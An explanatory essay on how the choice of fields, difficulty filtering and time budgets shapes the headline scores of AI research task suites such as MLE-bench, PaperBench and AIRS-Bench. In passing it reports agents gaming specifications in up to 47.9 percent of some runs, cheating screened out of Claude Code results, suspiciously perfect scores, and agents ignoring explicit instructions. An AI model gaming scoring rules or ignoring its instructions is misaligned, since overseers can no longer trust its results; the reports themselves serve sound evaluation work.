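# How the choice of field, difficulty and time budget shapes what AI research task suites show

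## What do the people who build an AI research task suite decide?

An AI research task suite is a fixed set of machine learning tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems with human experts and with one another. One task might be to build a classifier for medical images, another to reproduce the experiments in a published paper. The AI system writes the code, runs the experiments and chooses what to try next without human help, often for a day at a stretch. Interest in these suites comes partly from safety policy. Several AI companies have published frameworks that tie precautions to what their models can do unaided, and *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proposes its suite as a measure for the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

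Most readers know a suite by one headline number, such as the percentage of tasks on which a system succeeded. That number depends on the system and on three choices by the suite's curators, who select the tasks and set the conditions. They choose which fields of machine learning to include, such as vision, language or reinforcement learning (training by reward). They also choose which tasks to drop as too easy, too hard or too expensive to run, and how long agents and humans may work.

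### How a run proceeds

MLE-bench tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An agent is an AI model together with a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and prompts and controls when work continues or stops. For each competition, the agent receives a description, the training data and a set of test cases without their answers. It looks through the data, writes code, trains a predictive model, reads the errors and tries again. Its final output is a file of predictions. The agent can check the file's format any number of times, but the checker doesn't return a score.

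A grading program then compares the predictions with the hidden answers and places the result on the competition's original leaderboard. The attempt succeeds if that place would have earned a medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40 percent in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10 percent in one with 1,000 teams or more. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Chan and colleagues allowed 24 hours per competition on a machine with one A10 graphics processor (GPU), and normally ran each competition three times because results vary between runs.

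The scaffold can matter as much as the model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 4.4 percent with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands and 0.8 percent with MLAB. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until 24 hours had passed or it had produced 500 candidate solutions. The other two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, although they were instructed to use the full time. A time budget therefore sets only a maximum, and two agents with the same budget may do very different amounts of work. The scaffold also made a large difference with a newer model. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) raised GPT-5's success rate per run from 9.4 to 33.9 percent by changing the scaffold.

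### The main suites

Curators rarely invent their tasks. They prefer problems for which someone has already recorded a good answer, because that answer can serve as the human comparison. Kaggle is a ready source of such problems. MLE-bench takes competitions from it in 15 categories and labels each with the time an experienced engineer would need.

Published papers are the other large source of tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), on 12 topics. The agent must rebuild each paper's experiments without seeing the authors' code. A fresh machine reruns the agent's work, and an AI judge grades it against a rubric that the curators wrote with one of the paper's authors. For three of the papers, *PaperBench* also compares agents with people who hold or are studying for machine learning PhDs.

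Other suites built on papers require the agent to match or beat a known result. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 tasks from 17 papers and gives the agent no starting code. The agent's work is compared with the best published score, which the agent does not see. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides the datasets, evaluation code and older methods from each of five papers but withholds the paper's new method, and the agent has to find something as good. DeltaML-Bench has 48 tasks in five domains, and its agents work inside the untidy code that accompanied the original papers and try to beat each paper's result.

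Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, also start the agent from an established method, on 18 tasks in ten domains that include fairness, privacy and continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). They count the budget in experiments, giving the agent 100 steps, each of which is one run of the task's validation command. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, chose short tasks. Their seven problems use well-known datasets, and six require the agent to train its model from scratch, within two hours at most.

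RE-Bench has seven difficult research engineering tasks, each eight hours long, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines them with 97 tasks from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, to estimate the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time.

| Suite | Source of tasks | Tasks | Fields | Agent budget | Human standard | Described by |
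|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | 75 | 15 problem categories | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | Competition leaderboards | Chan and colleagues |
| PaperBench | ICML 2024 papers | 20 | 12 research topics | No limit in the rules | PhD-level attempts on three papers | Starace and colleagues |
| RE-Bench | Research engineering problems | 7 | Machine learning engineering | Eight-hour tasks | Average score of human attempts lasting 7–9 hours | Kwa and colleagues |
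| AIRS-Bench | 17 papers | 20 | Seven categories, from question answering to molecules | 24 hours, one H200 GPU | Best published result | Lupidi and colleagues |
| FML-bench | Public research code | 18 | Ten domains | 100 steps, each validation run within 40 minutes on one GPU | Published baseline | Zou and colleagues |
| ResearchGym | Five papers from 2025 conferences | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | Five areas, including reinforcement learning | 12–24 hours and $10–20, one GPU | The authors' withheld method | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
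| DeltaML-Bench | Papers with public code | 48 | Five domains | Four runs of 6 hours or two of 12, one H100 GPU | Published baseline | Moukpe and colleagues |
| 1GC-7RC | Standard datasets | 7 | Six fields | 40–120 minutes, one A100 GPU | Curators' baseline script | Kampa and colleagues |

The column for the human standard varies the most. A medal on MLE-bench means finishing near the top of a contest that people often worked on for weeks. A positive score on 1GC-7RC means improving on a deliberately simple script. Kampa and colleagues print values from the literature next to their results, but warn that the set-ups are not directly comparable. Only PaperBench and RE-Bench use results from people who worked on the suite's own tasks for a recorded time. Such a comparison still has to define "human", because people may work with AI tools. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a newer suite in which AI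 systems build AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant.

### The headline score as a weighted sum

Almost every headline score of this kind has the form

S(m) = Σ w(t) × s(m, t, b)

where the sum runs over the tasks t. S(m) is the headline score of model m, run in some fixed scaffold. The weight w(t) is the share of the total that task t carries, and the weights add up to one. The last term, s(m, t, b), is the model's score on task t with budget b. The field mix is then the sum of the weights in each field. Discarding a task sets its weight to zero and spreads that weight over the tasks that remain, so filtering by difficulty also works through w. The time budget works through s.

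MLE-bench gives each competition a weight of 1/75, and its score s is the fraction of attempts that win a medal. PaperBench gives each paper a weight of 1/20, although the rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 entries. Within a paper, the curators set each entry's weight by hand, based on its importance rather than its difficulty. Many of Kwa and colleagues' tasks come in families of similar tasks, so when they average success rates, they weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

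Tasks with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the average score. In 1GC-7RC each task has a weight of 1/7, and its score s is the relative improvement over the baseline. The baseline for classifying small images has an accuracy of 0.343, so a perfect classifier would be an improvement of 192 percent. The baseline for the task on tabular data already reaches 0.806, so a perfect score would be an improvement of only 24 percent. The image task can therefore add up to 27 percentage points to the average, while the tabular task can add fewer than four.

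AIRS-Bench uses a logarithmic scale instead, on which going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts for as much as going from 0.99 to 0.999. The best published result is set to 1 and the worst result of any tested agent to 0. If the curators add an agent weaker than all the others, the zero point moves down, and every other agent below the published best gets a higher score even though its results haven't changed.

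Curators consider many more tasks than they keep. Lupidi and colleagues built and tried about 100 tasks for AIRS-Bench and kept 20, to keep the suite accurate and practical to run. Removing even one task can change the result for a whole category. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a later agent's results on each AIRS-Bench task, including the two in the code category. The agent beat the published best on code generation, averaging 0.231 against 0.187, but fell short of it on code retrieval, averaging 0.504 against 0.611. If the curators had kept only one of these tasks, their choice would have determined whether the agent was ahead of human researchers in that category or behind them.

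People who later use a suite choose the field, difficulty and time budget again. A full pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU hours, and its creators recommend the 22 low-complexity competitions to anyone who finds that too much. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses only those 22, leaving out the other 53, and measures average leaderboard percentile instead of counting medals as MLE-bench does. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) keeps MLE-bench's grading scripts but runs nine tabular tasks, some from other Kaggle competitions, for two hours each and without a GPU. The researchers chose this setup to limit cost, because the study already needed over a thousand runs with a cheap model, and a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

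Even a run of all 75 competitions may differ from the original setup. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had the usual 24 hours but up to two GPUs. In 2024 a second GPU made no clear difference, since GPT-4o showed no sign of trying to use it, but an agent from 2026 might.

GPT-5's success rate per run on DeltaML-Bench rose from 33.9 to 49.0 percent when Moukpe and colleagues gave it two twelve-hour runs per task instead of four six-hour runs. Whether the longer runs are better depends on whether one wants a higher success rate per run or at least one success per task. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, four short runs would produce at least one success on 81 percent of tasks and two long runs on 74 percent. The real figures must be lower because some tasks are harder than others, but the example shows that a full description of the budget b includes how the 24 hours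 per task are divided into runs.

The time limit can also affect which agent design looks best. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested two ways of helping an agent choose its next experiment on AIRS-Bench. One only reasons about the candidates, while the other first runs small pilot experiments, which take time. The version with pilots lags early in the run but leads after 24 hours, with 0.729 against 0.711.

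### Beating humans on a suite, and doing AI research

People use such scores to claim that an agent beats humans on these tasks under these conditions, and also to make the much broader claim that the agent can do AI research. A suite can support the narrower claim directly, although even that takes more care than reading off the number.

When AIRS-Bench appeared in February 2026, agents had beaten the best published result on four of its 20 tasks, and the best agent averaged about 0.40 on a scale where 1 is the best published result. By August, Foster and colleagues had reached 0.729 with a newer model and a changed evaluation procedure. But a high score may come from an unfair solution. On one language task, the agent in *AIRA_2* beat the best published result in all four runs, with a perfect score in at least one, but these results are reported with a warning that perfect scores usually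 reflect unfair solutions. On DeltaML-Bench, Moukpe and colleagues found specification gaming, where the agent gets the score without doing the intended work, in as many as 47.9 percent of runs with one of their scaffolds.

Builders also need to state the conditions behind a comparison with humans. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, won an average of seven gold medals on MLE-bench, more than the five required for the title of Kaggle Grandmaster. This is limited evidence about how the model compares with expert humans in general. Chan and colleagues point out that not all of the original competitions awarded medals, that they had altered some of the datasets, and that the agent often had newer techniques than the people it was compared with.

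There is some support for the broader claim. Chan and colleagues believe that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that the tasks share some underlying difficulty and that a score reflects more than a set of unrelated successes. They also found that performance improved at a similar rate on tidier tasks and on messier ones, which have features such as unclear feedback or information that the agent must look for.

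At any given length, though, models did worse on messier tasks, and real research is messy. Kaggle competitions come with a clear question, clean data and a fixed measure of success, whereas Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in real research, finding the data and the measure is part of the problem. ResearchGym is closer to real research, and its results show a gap between an agent's best and typical performance. An agent built on GPT-5 improved on the older methods in one of 15 attempts. In that attempt it also surpassed the method of a 2025 ICML spotlight paper, which had been withheld from it. Across all its attempts, it completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a similar gap with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

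The broader claim follows from the narrower one only if the agent would have done about as well on the tasks the suite leaves out. That assumption is doubtful because curators do not drop tasks at random. Moukpe and colleagues discarded any project whose training would take more than 24 hours, and Garikaparthi and colleagues excluded papers whose experiments needed more than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. Both rules are sensible ways to keep a suite affordable, but they also remove the large and slow experiments on which much of frontier AI research depends. A good score on the remaining tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would do on those experiments.

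## Does the mix of machine learning fields change who comes out ahead?

When curators drop slow or expensive projects, they also change the field mix, because some fields of machine learning need more time and hardware than others. A different mix can change which of two agents scores higher, but only if each agent beats the other in some field. Published results include such cases, but most involve so few tasks that the difference could disappear if the experiment were repeated. The larger differences are between kinds of research work, such as watching a training run and writing production code.

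### Where the field mix comes from

Most curators pick a source of tasks, and that source largely determines the mix of fields. In most Kaggle competitions, people predict something about images, text or rows in a table, so a suite drawn from Kaggle consists mostly of prediction problems. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, set aside the less carefully vetted community competitions, and screened the remaining 586 by hand to choose the 75 in MLE-bench.

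MLE-bench included a competition only if the curators could compute its metric on their own machines and the final submission was a CSV file, here a plain table of predictions. The training and test data also had to come from the same distribution, so that the curators could make a new test set from the public data. These rules make grading easy and objective, but they exclude work whose product isn't a table of predictions, such as a program that learns to play a game or code that makes a large model answer faster. Neither reinforcement learning nor systems work (making training and serving run efficiently on the hardware) appears among the categories in MLE-bench's results.

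The remaining fields have very unequal shares. Because each attempt on MLE-bench either wins a medal or doesn't, the approximate number of attempts can be calculated from the medal rate p and its standard error SE, as n ≈ p(1 − p)/SE². For o1-preview on image classification, p is 0.179 and SE is 0.018, which gives about 450 attempts out of roughly 1,200. Image classification therefore has more than a third of the weight in the headline score. Some of the competitions are also closely related. Three of the 75 are successive years of a plant identification contest, and two more are successive years of a contest on wildlife camera photographs. MLE-bench counts each of them in full, whereas Kwa and colleagues' square-root rule would count the three plant contests as 1.7 tasks.

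PaperBench has a different mix of fields because its papers come from a research conference. Starace and colleagues considered every ICML 2024 paper selected as a spotlight or for a talk, and picked 20 that suited replication. By the conference's topic labels, four are on reinforcement learning, four on large language models, three on probabilistic methods, two on robustness and none on systems. The labels are only a rough guide to content, though. A paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget is labeled "Deep Learning: Everything Else", and one of the four language-model papers is about making training and inference more efficient, which is close to systems work.

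The influence of each field on a suite's score depends on how the tasks are weighted as well as which ones are selected. PaperBench weights its papers equally, so those with the language-model label make up 20 percent of the score. Weighting them by the number of entries in their rubrics would reduce that share to 8 percent and give 23 percent to a single paper on neural networks for physics equations.

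PaperBench can include fields that MLE-bench can't because a task with a rubric doesn't need a single metric. But each rubric took several weeks of work, which keeps the number of papers small. The AI judge also makes mistakes. Its F1 score against human grading was 0.83, where 1 would mean no errors.

Hardware narrows the mix further. The single GPU in MLE-bench's standard setup has 24 gigabytes of memory. PaperBench's rules set no hardware limit, but Starace and colleagues reran the agents' finished code on one GPU of the same type, for at most 12 hours. These limits suit small models but exclude work such as training a large language model across hundreds of GPUs, where machines fail and fall out of sync in ways that don't occur in small experiments. A few systems tasks do fit on a small machine and have a clear score. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model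 as fast as possible.

An agent may not need the hardware it is given. In 2024, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1 percent of attempts on MLE-bench without a GPU and 8.7 percent with the standard one, a difference well within the margin of error. It apparently won its medals in competitions where methods that need little computation are enough. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it does work that needs a GPU, although the suite includes plenty of such work.

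### When new weights reverse a ranking

Suppose that a suite covers two fields and gives field 1 a weight of w and field 2 a weight of 1 − w. Agent A leads agent B by a in field 1, and B leads A by b in field 2, where a and b are both positive. A's lead in the total score is then

w × a − (1 − w) × b = w × (a + b) − b

and this lead is zero when

w = b / (a + b)

A comes out ahead if field 1 has more weight than this, and B comes out ahead if field 1 has less.

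As an invented example, suppose agent A scores 0.60 in field 1 and 0.30 in field 2, while agent B scores 0.45 and 0.40. A leads by 0.15 in field 1 and B leads by 0.10 in field 2, so they tie when field 1's weight is 0.10/(0.15 + 0.10), or 40 percent. A wins above that weight and B wins below it. With equal weights, A wins by 0.450 to 0.425. If the curators give field 1 a weight of 30 percent, the same scores put B ahead by 0.415 to 0.390.

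With more than two fields, A's total lead over B is the weighted sum of its leads in each field. Some choice of weights puts B ahead if and only if B leads in at least one field, though it may be a choice no sensible curator would make.

The flipping point also depends on the scoring scale. If the scale doubles all differences in field 1, a becomes 0.30 and the ranking flips at 25 percent instead of 40. The unequal baselines in 1GC-7RC have this kind of effect. Readers therefore learn little about a suite from its field weights unless they also know the scale.

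Both a and b are estimates. If B's true lead in field 2 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the flipping point could be anywhere from 25 to 50 percent. With equal weights, A would still be ahead or, at worst, tied, but at 40 percent it would be unclear which was better.

### What the results by field show

MLE-bench has some of the most detailed results by field. Chan and colleagues divide them into 19 categories, somewhat finer than the 15 they count elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of attempts that won a medal, with standard errors, for four of their six agents in selected categories. All the models date from 2024.

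| Category | o1-preview with AIDE | GPT-4o with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | GPT-4o with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 17.9 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 3.2 | 4.1 ± 2.0 |
| Text classification | 11.7 ± 2.5 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 | 8.6 ± 4.8 |
| Tabular data | 18.9 ± 3.3 | 18.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 8.2 | 20.0 ± 7.4 |
| Audio classification | 24.5 ± 6.0 | 19.8 ± 3.7 | 27.3 ± 14.1 | 9.1 ± 9.1 |
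| Image regression | 60.0 ± 8.4 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 16.7 ± 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Training language models | 33.3 ± 8.0 | 9.1 ± 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning language models | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All competitions | 16.9 ± 1.1 | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |

With the AIDE scaffold, o1-preview did at least as well as GPT-4o in all 19 categories. On these figures, no mix of fields could have put GPT-4o ahead, but the mix could have greatly changed the size of the gap. The two models were 33 points apart on image regression (predicting a number from a picture) but practically equal on tabular data, so a suite of only tabular problems would have shown almost no advantage for o1-preview.

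In eight categories, including object detection and image segmentation, none of the six agents won a medal. These categories lower every agent's score but don't affect the ranking, which comes entirely from the other eleven.

The six agents also rank in the same order as in the official results if each of the 19 categories counts equally, whatever its number of competitions. o1-preview then averages 15.2 percent, followed by GPT-4o with AIDE (7.0), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.6), GPT-4o with OpenHands (2.2), Llama 3.1 (1.1) and GPT-4o with the MLAB scaffold (0.6). This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, because a model that is better in one field is then usually better in others too.

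With AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than GPT-4o overall but slightly higher on image classification, tabular data and audio. Each of these leads is smaller than its standard error. Claude's 27.3 percent medal rate on audio comes from three medals in 11 attempts, so one fewer medal would have put it behind GPT-4o.

The mix of fields could change which of two scaffolds around the same model ranks higher. With GPT-4o, AIDE led OpenHands by 4.6 points on image classification but trailed it by 7.4 points on text classification. In a suite made up of only these two fields, AIDE would rank higher only if image classification had more than 62 percent of the weight (7.4/12.0). Equal weights would put OpenHands ahead, the opposite of the ranking on MLE-bench as a whole. But OpenHands's lead on text is only about one and a half times its standard error and corresponds to three medals in 35 attempts.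 MLAB, the weakest scaffold overall, also did slightly better than AIDE on text, which makes it somewhat more plausible that AIDE is really weak there.

Many other suites are too small to show reliably which agent leads in each field. In PaperBench, FML-bench, AIRS-Bench and 1GC-7RC, a field often has only one or two tasks. DeltaML-Bench does better, with about ten tasks per domain. If the difference between two agents' scores varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented but not extreme figure), a lead of 0.15 in one field would need 16 tasks to reach twice its standard error, and a lead of 0.10 would need 36.

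When a field has only one or two tasks, it is also hard to tell whether a difference comes from the field or from the individual tasks. The *AIRA_2* agent's results on AIRS-Bench's two code tasks went in opposite directions, which an average for the field would have hidden.

### Kinds of research work inside OpenAI

A field label describes a task's subject, but tasks also differ in the kind of work they involve. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how its staff use AI agents for different kinds of work. The November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching such runs, and 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

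A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives rates of 72 percent for answering technical questions and 29 percent for building the environments where models are trained and tested. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved.

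An average of such different rates depends heavily on the weights. The table applies four invented sets of weights to the first three kinds of work.

| Monitoring training runs | Launching training runs | Inference and serving code | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | one third | 46% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 31% |

The same agents could thus average 59 percent in one suite and 31 percent in another, even if they do each kind of work equally well in both. The average falls by 5.4 points for every 10 percent of the weight that a curator moves from monitoring to inference code.

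It isn't obvious which weights would be realistic, but one option is to follow actual use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that writing research and infrastructure code was by far the largest use of agents in OpenAI's September figures. That favours weights like those in the lower half of the table, although agents may find research code easier than serving code.

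Weights based on use are also biased, because people mostly delegate tasks they expect an agent to do well. OpenAI sorts research into six phases, from choosing directions to communicating findings, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. An average weighted by use would therefore give planning little weight, even if it matters a lot to the research.

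The warning about a changing set of tasks applies to OpenAI's most prominent result. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the success rate for each kind of work had stayed fixed, the 23-point rise on the shorter tasks would have required researchers to move about 43 percent of all delegated work from inference code to monitoring. A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, so the agents probably did improve. A smaller shift, or a move towards easier tasks of each kind, could still account for part of the rise. If researchers instead trusted agents with harder work over time, the rise could understate the improvement.

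All of these numbers are OpenAI's own estimates, both of the agents' success and of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI gives no success rates for people on the same tasks, so its figures show which kinds of work agents do better or worse at, but not where they are ahead of the researchers.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that task suites overstate what agents can do. He says people who build suites favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones in real work because a program must be able to mark each task as a success or a failure. He compares the length of the tasks that agents complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take a human. He estimates this length at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible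 requests and faulty tools. The length he derives from the task suite of METR, the evaluation organisation behind Kwa and colleagues' paper, is 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of that gap has little to do with the choice of tasks. The figure based on METR's suite is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and the tasks' lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If that factor applied in full, task selection, messier conditions and errors in the estimates would still have to explain a roughly threefold gap.

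### Research questions without a scoring rule

Most of the work in OpenAI's categories has a recognisable end. In more open research, the researcher has to decide which hypothesis to test, notice when a result means nothing and sometimes start again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing, to investigate those questions and write a paper. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers. Since nobody had published the original findings, the agents couldn't have seen them in training or found them online.

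The reviewers clearly rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and then never fundamentally changed course. Reviews from their own AI tools included many of the objections the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had.

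A shortage of resources doesn't explain the failures. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although the researchers had encouraged them to use it. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, however. If agents produced acceptable papers on half of all such questions, they would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time, and a success rate as high as 78 percent can't be ruled out at the usual 5 percent level. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and after working on the same question for months they may have preferred their own approach. The agents can't be compared with people working for six days either, because the reviewers judged the results against research that had taken far longer.

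Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had a lot of freedom in designing and interpreting the study, and that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the group still disagrees about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they got stuck on early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. A better scaffold might help with the second problem, so the result applies more to these particular agents than to the models inside them.

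Even with these limits, the study covers a kind of work that most suites leave out, and the reversal condition applies to it as to any field. If, again with invented numbers, agents lead human experts by 0.15 on automatically scored tasks and trail them by 0.40 on open-ended questions, the experts come out ahead overall when automatically scored tasks make up less than about 73 percent of the total. A suite with only automatically scored tasks would put the agents ahead, and adding more of them would not correct that.

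A weighted average may be the wrong summary if one kind of work has to wait for another. Kirgis and colleagues refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If agents do half of a research project a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 50.5 percent of its former time. That makes it about twice as fast, whereas the plain average of the two speed-ups is about fifty.

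How much weight open-ended work deserves therefore depends on how AI progress happens. If companies can improve their best models mainly by raising measurable scores, suites of automatically scored tasks cover most of what matters. Kirgis and colleagues expect quick gains on narrow goals such as efficiency but doubt that these will add up to broad self-improvement, and they regard the question as unsettled. They note that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and cheaper. That seems at odds with OpenAI's 25 percent success rate for inference and serving code, but a low success rate is less of an obstacle when people can measure the result. If four attempts were independent and each had a 25 percent chance of success, there would be a 68 percent chance of at least one success, which a speed test could identify. Open-ended questions have no such test, so somebody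 would have to read all four papers to find a good one.

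## How does filtering tasks by difficulty change the result?

After choosing the fields, curators decide how hard the tasks should be. They may drop tasks that every agent solves, tasks that no agent solves, or tasks that would take too long. Any of these choices can widen or shrink the gap between two agents' scores even though the agents have not changed, and some can reverse it. The effect depends largely on whose results or judgement the curators use to rate difficulty.

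### From 5,673 competitions to 75

MLE-bench's selection rules produced a hard suite, even though its curators did not choose competitions by how well models performed on them. Chan and colleagues excluded community contests from the 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, which left 586. They kept 75 of those after at least two engineers from leading AI companies had screened each one. They set aside seven more for developing agents, so that nobody would need to tune an agent on the test competitions.

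Besides the rules that made grading possible, the engineers also set rules about the tasks' content. Winning a medal had to require machine learning skills that are still relevant, and the description had to make the task clear without the discussion forum. They also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle.

Weco, the company behind the AIDE scaffold, had reported that AIDE beat more than half of the human competitors on a set of Kaggle competitions Weco selected. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time beat the median competitor on MLE-bench only about 10 percent of the time. They take this as evidence that the competitions in MLE-bench are harder than the ones Weco chose.

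Each competition has a complexity tier based on an estimate of how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting the time to train models.

| Tier | Engineer's estimated time | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 2 hours | 22 |
| Medium | 2 to 10 hours | 38 |
| High | Over 10 hours | 15 |

Chan and colleagues assigned the tiers by hand, from the point of view of an engineer with today's tools, and say they may have to revise the tiers as tools improve. Because training time doesn't count, a competition with a huge dataset can still be Low, such as one to predict New York taxi fares, which has 55 million training examples.

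Running only one tier also changes the mix of fields. The Low tier, for instance, has no object detection or image segmentation. Its competitions are also older, and *ScienceFlow* dates all 22 to 2022 or earlier. In 2024, agents struggled to win medals in competitions that ended after 2022, so a score on the Low tier alone leaves out a group of tasks that was especially hard for them.

### Results by tier, 2024 and 2026

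Several agents from 2026 have results on all 75 competitions. In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had 12 hours per competition instead of the usual 24. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) compare their agent Praxist with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table gives the percentage of medals in each tier.

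| Agent and model | Year | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 2024 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 2024 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 |
| ScienceFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
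| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Praxist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 90.9 | 81.6 | 60.0 | 80.0 |

The results for Praxist and Claude Code are not comparable with the others. Li and colleagues ran each system through the suite once. For each competition, they report Praxist's best official score among the attempts that passed an integrity check. An agent that has to choose its final submission without seeing official scores lacks this advantage. Claude Code has no accepted score on five competitions after a screen for serious cheating, and these count as failures. Praxist's lead is also five medals, 60 to 55.

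The amount of progress since 2024 depends heavily on the tier. From o1-preview with AIDE to ScienceFlow, the medal rate grew by a factor of 2.3 on Low competitions and more than eight on Medium ones. Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since the Low rate started at 34 percent and couldn't have risen eightfold.

In 2024, some agents won medals more often on High-tier competitions than on Medium ones. GPT-4o's medal rate was 5.6 percent on High and 3.2 percent on Medium, a difference of about twice its standard error. o1-preview showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The 2026 agents in the table, however, do 17 to 30 points better on Medium than on High. This is probably because the High tier combines a few competitions that suited even early agents with a larger number in which the best agents still fail to win medals.

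### Rankings that depend on the tier

Of the four models Chan and colleagues tested with AIDE, o1-preview led in every difficulty tier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed GPT-4o in every tier except Low, where it led by 0.4 points, far less than its standard error of 4.9.

The public leaderboard entries that *ScienceFlow* reproduces show a clearer reversal. R&D-Agent running GPT-5 and Neo, an agent whose underlying model is undisclosed, score almost the same on the full suite, at 35.1 and 34.2 percent. R&D-Agent leads by 68.2 to 48.5 percent on the 22 Low competitions, but Neo leads by 28.3 to 21.4 percent on the other 53. Both differences are more than three times their standard errors, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain them.

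By the formula for when a ranking flips, R&D-Agent ranks above Neo only if Low competitions have more than 26 percent of the weight. In MLE-bench they have 29 percent. If the benchmark had included 18 Low competitions instead of 22, and the agents' medal rates in each group had stayed the same, Neo would have finished first. However, both agents used time limits of 12 or 36 hours instead of the standard 24, so their strengths may partly reflect different time budgets.

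Results for different models in the same scaffold are less clear. R&D-Agent with GPT-5 beats R&D-Agent with o3 and GPT-4.1 combined by 17 points on Low competitions but trails it by 4 points on High ones. The 4-point deficit is a difference of two medals in 45 attempts, and the two entries also had different time limits.

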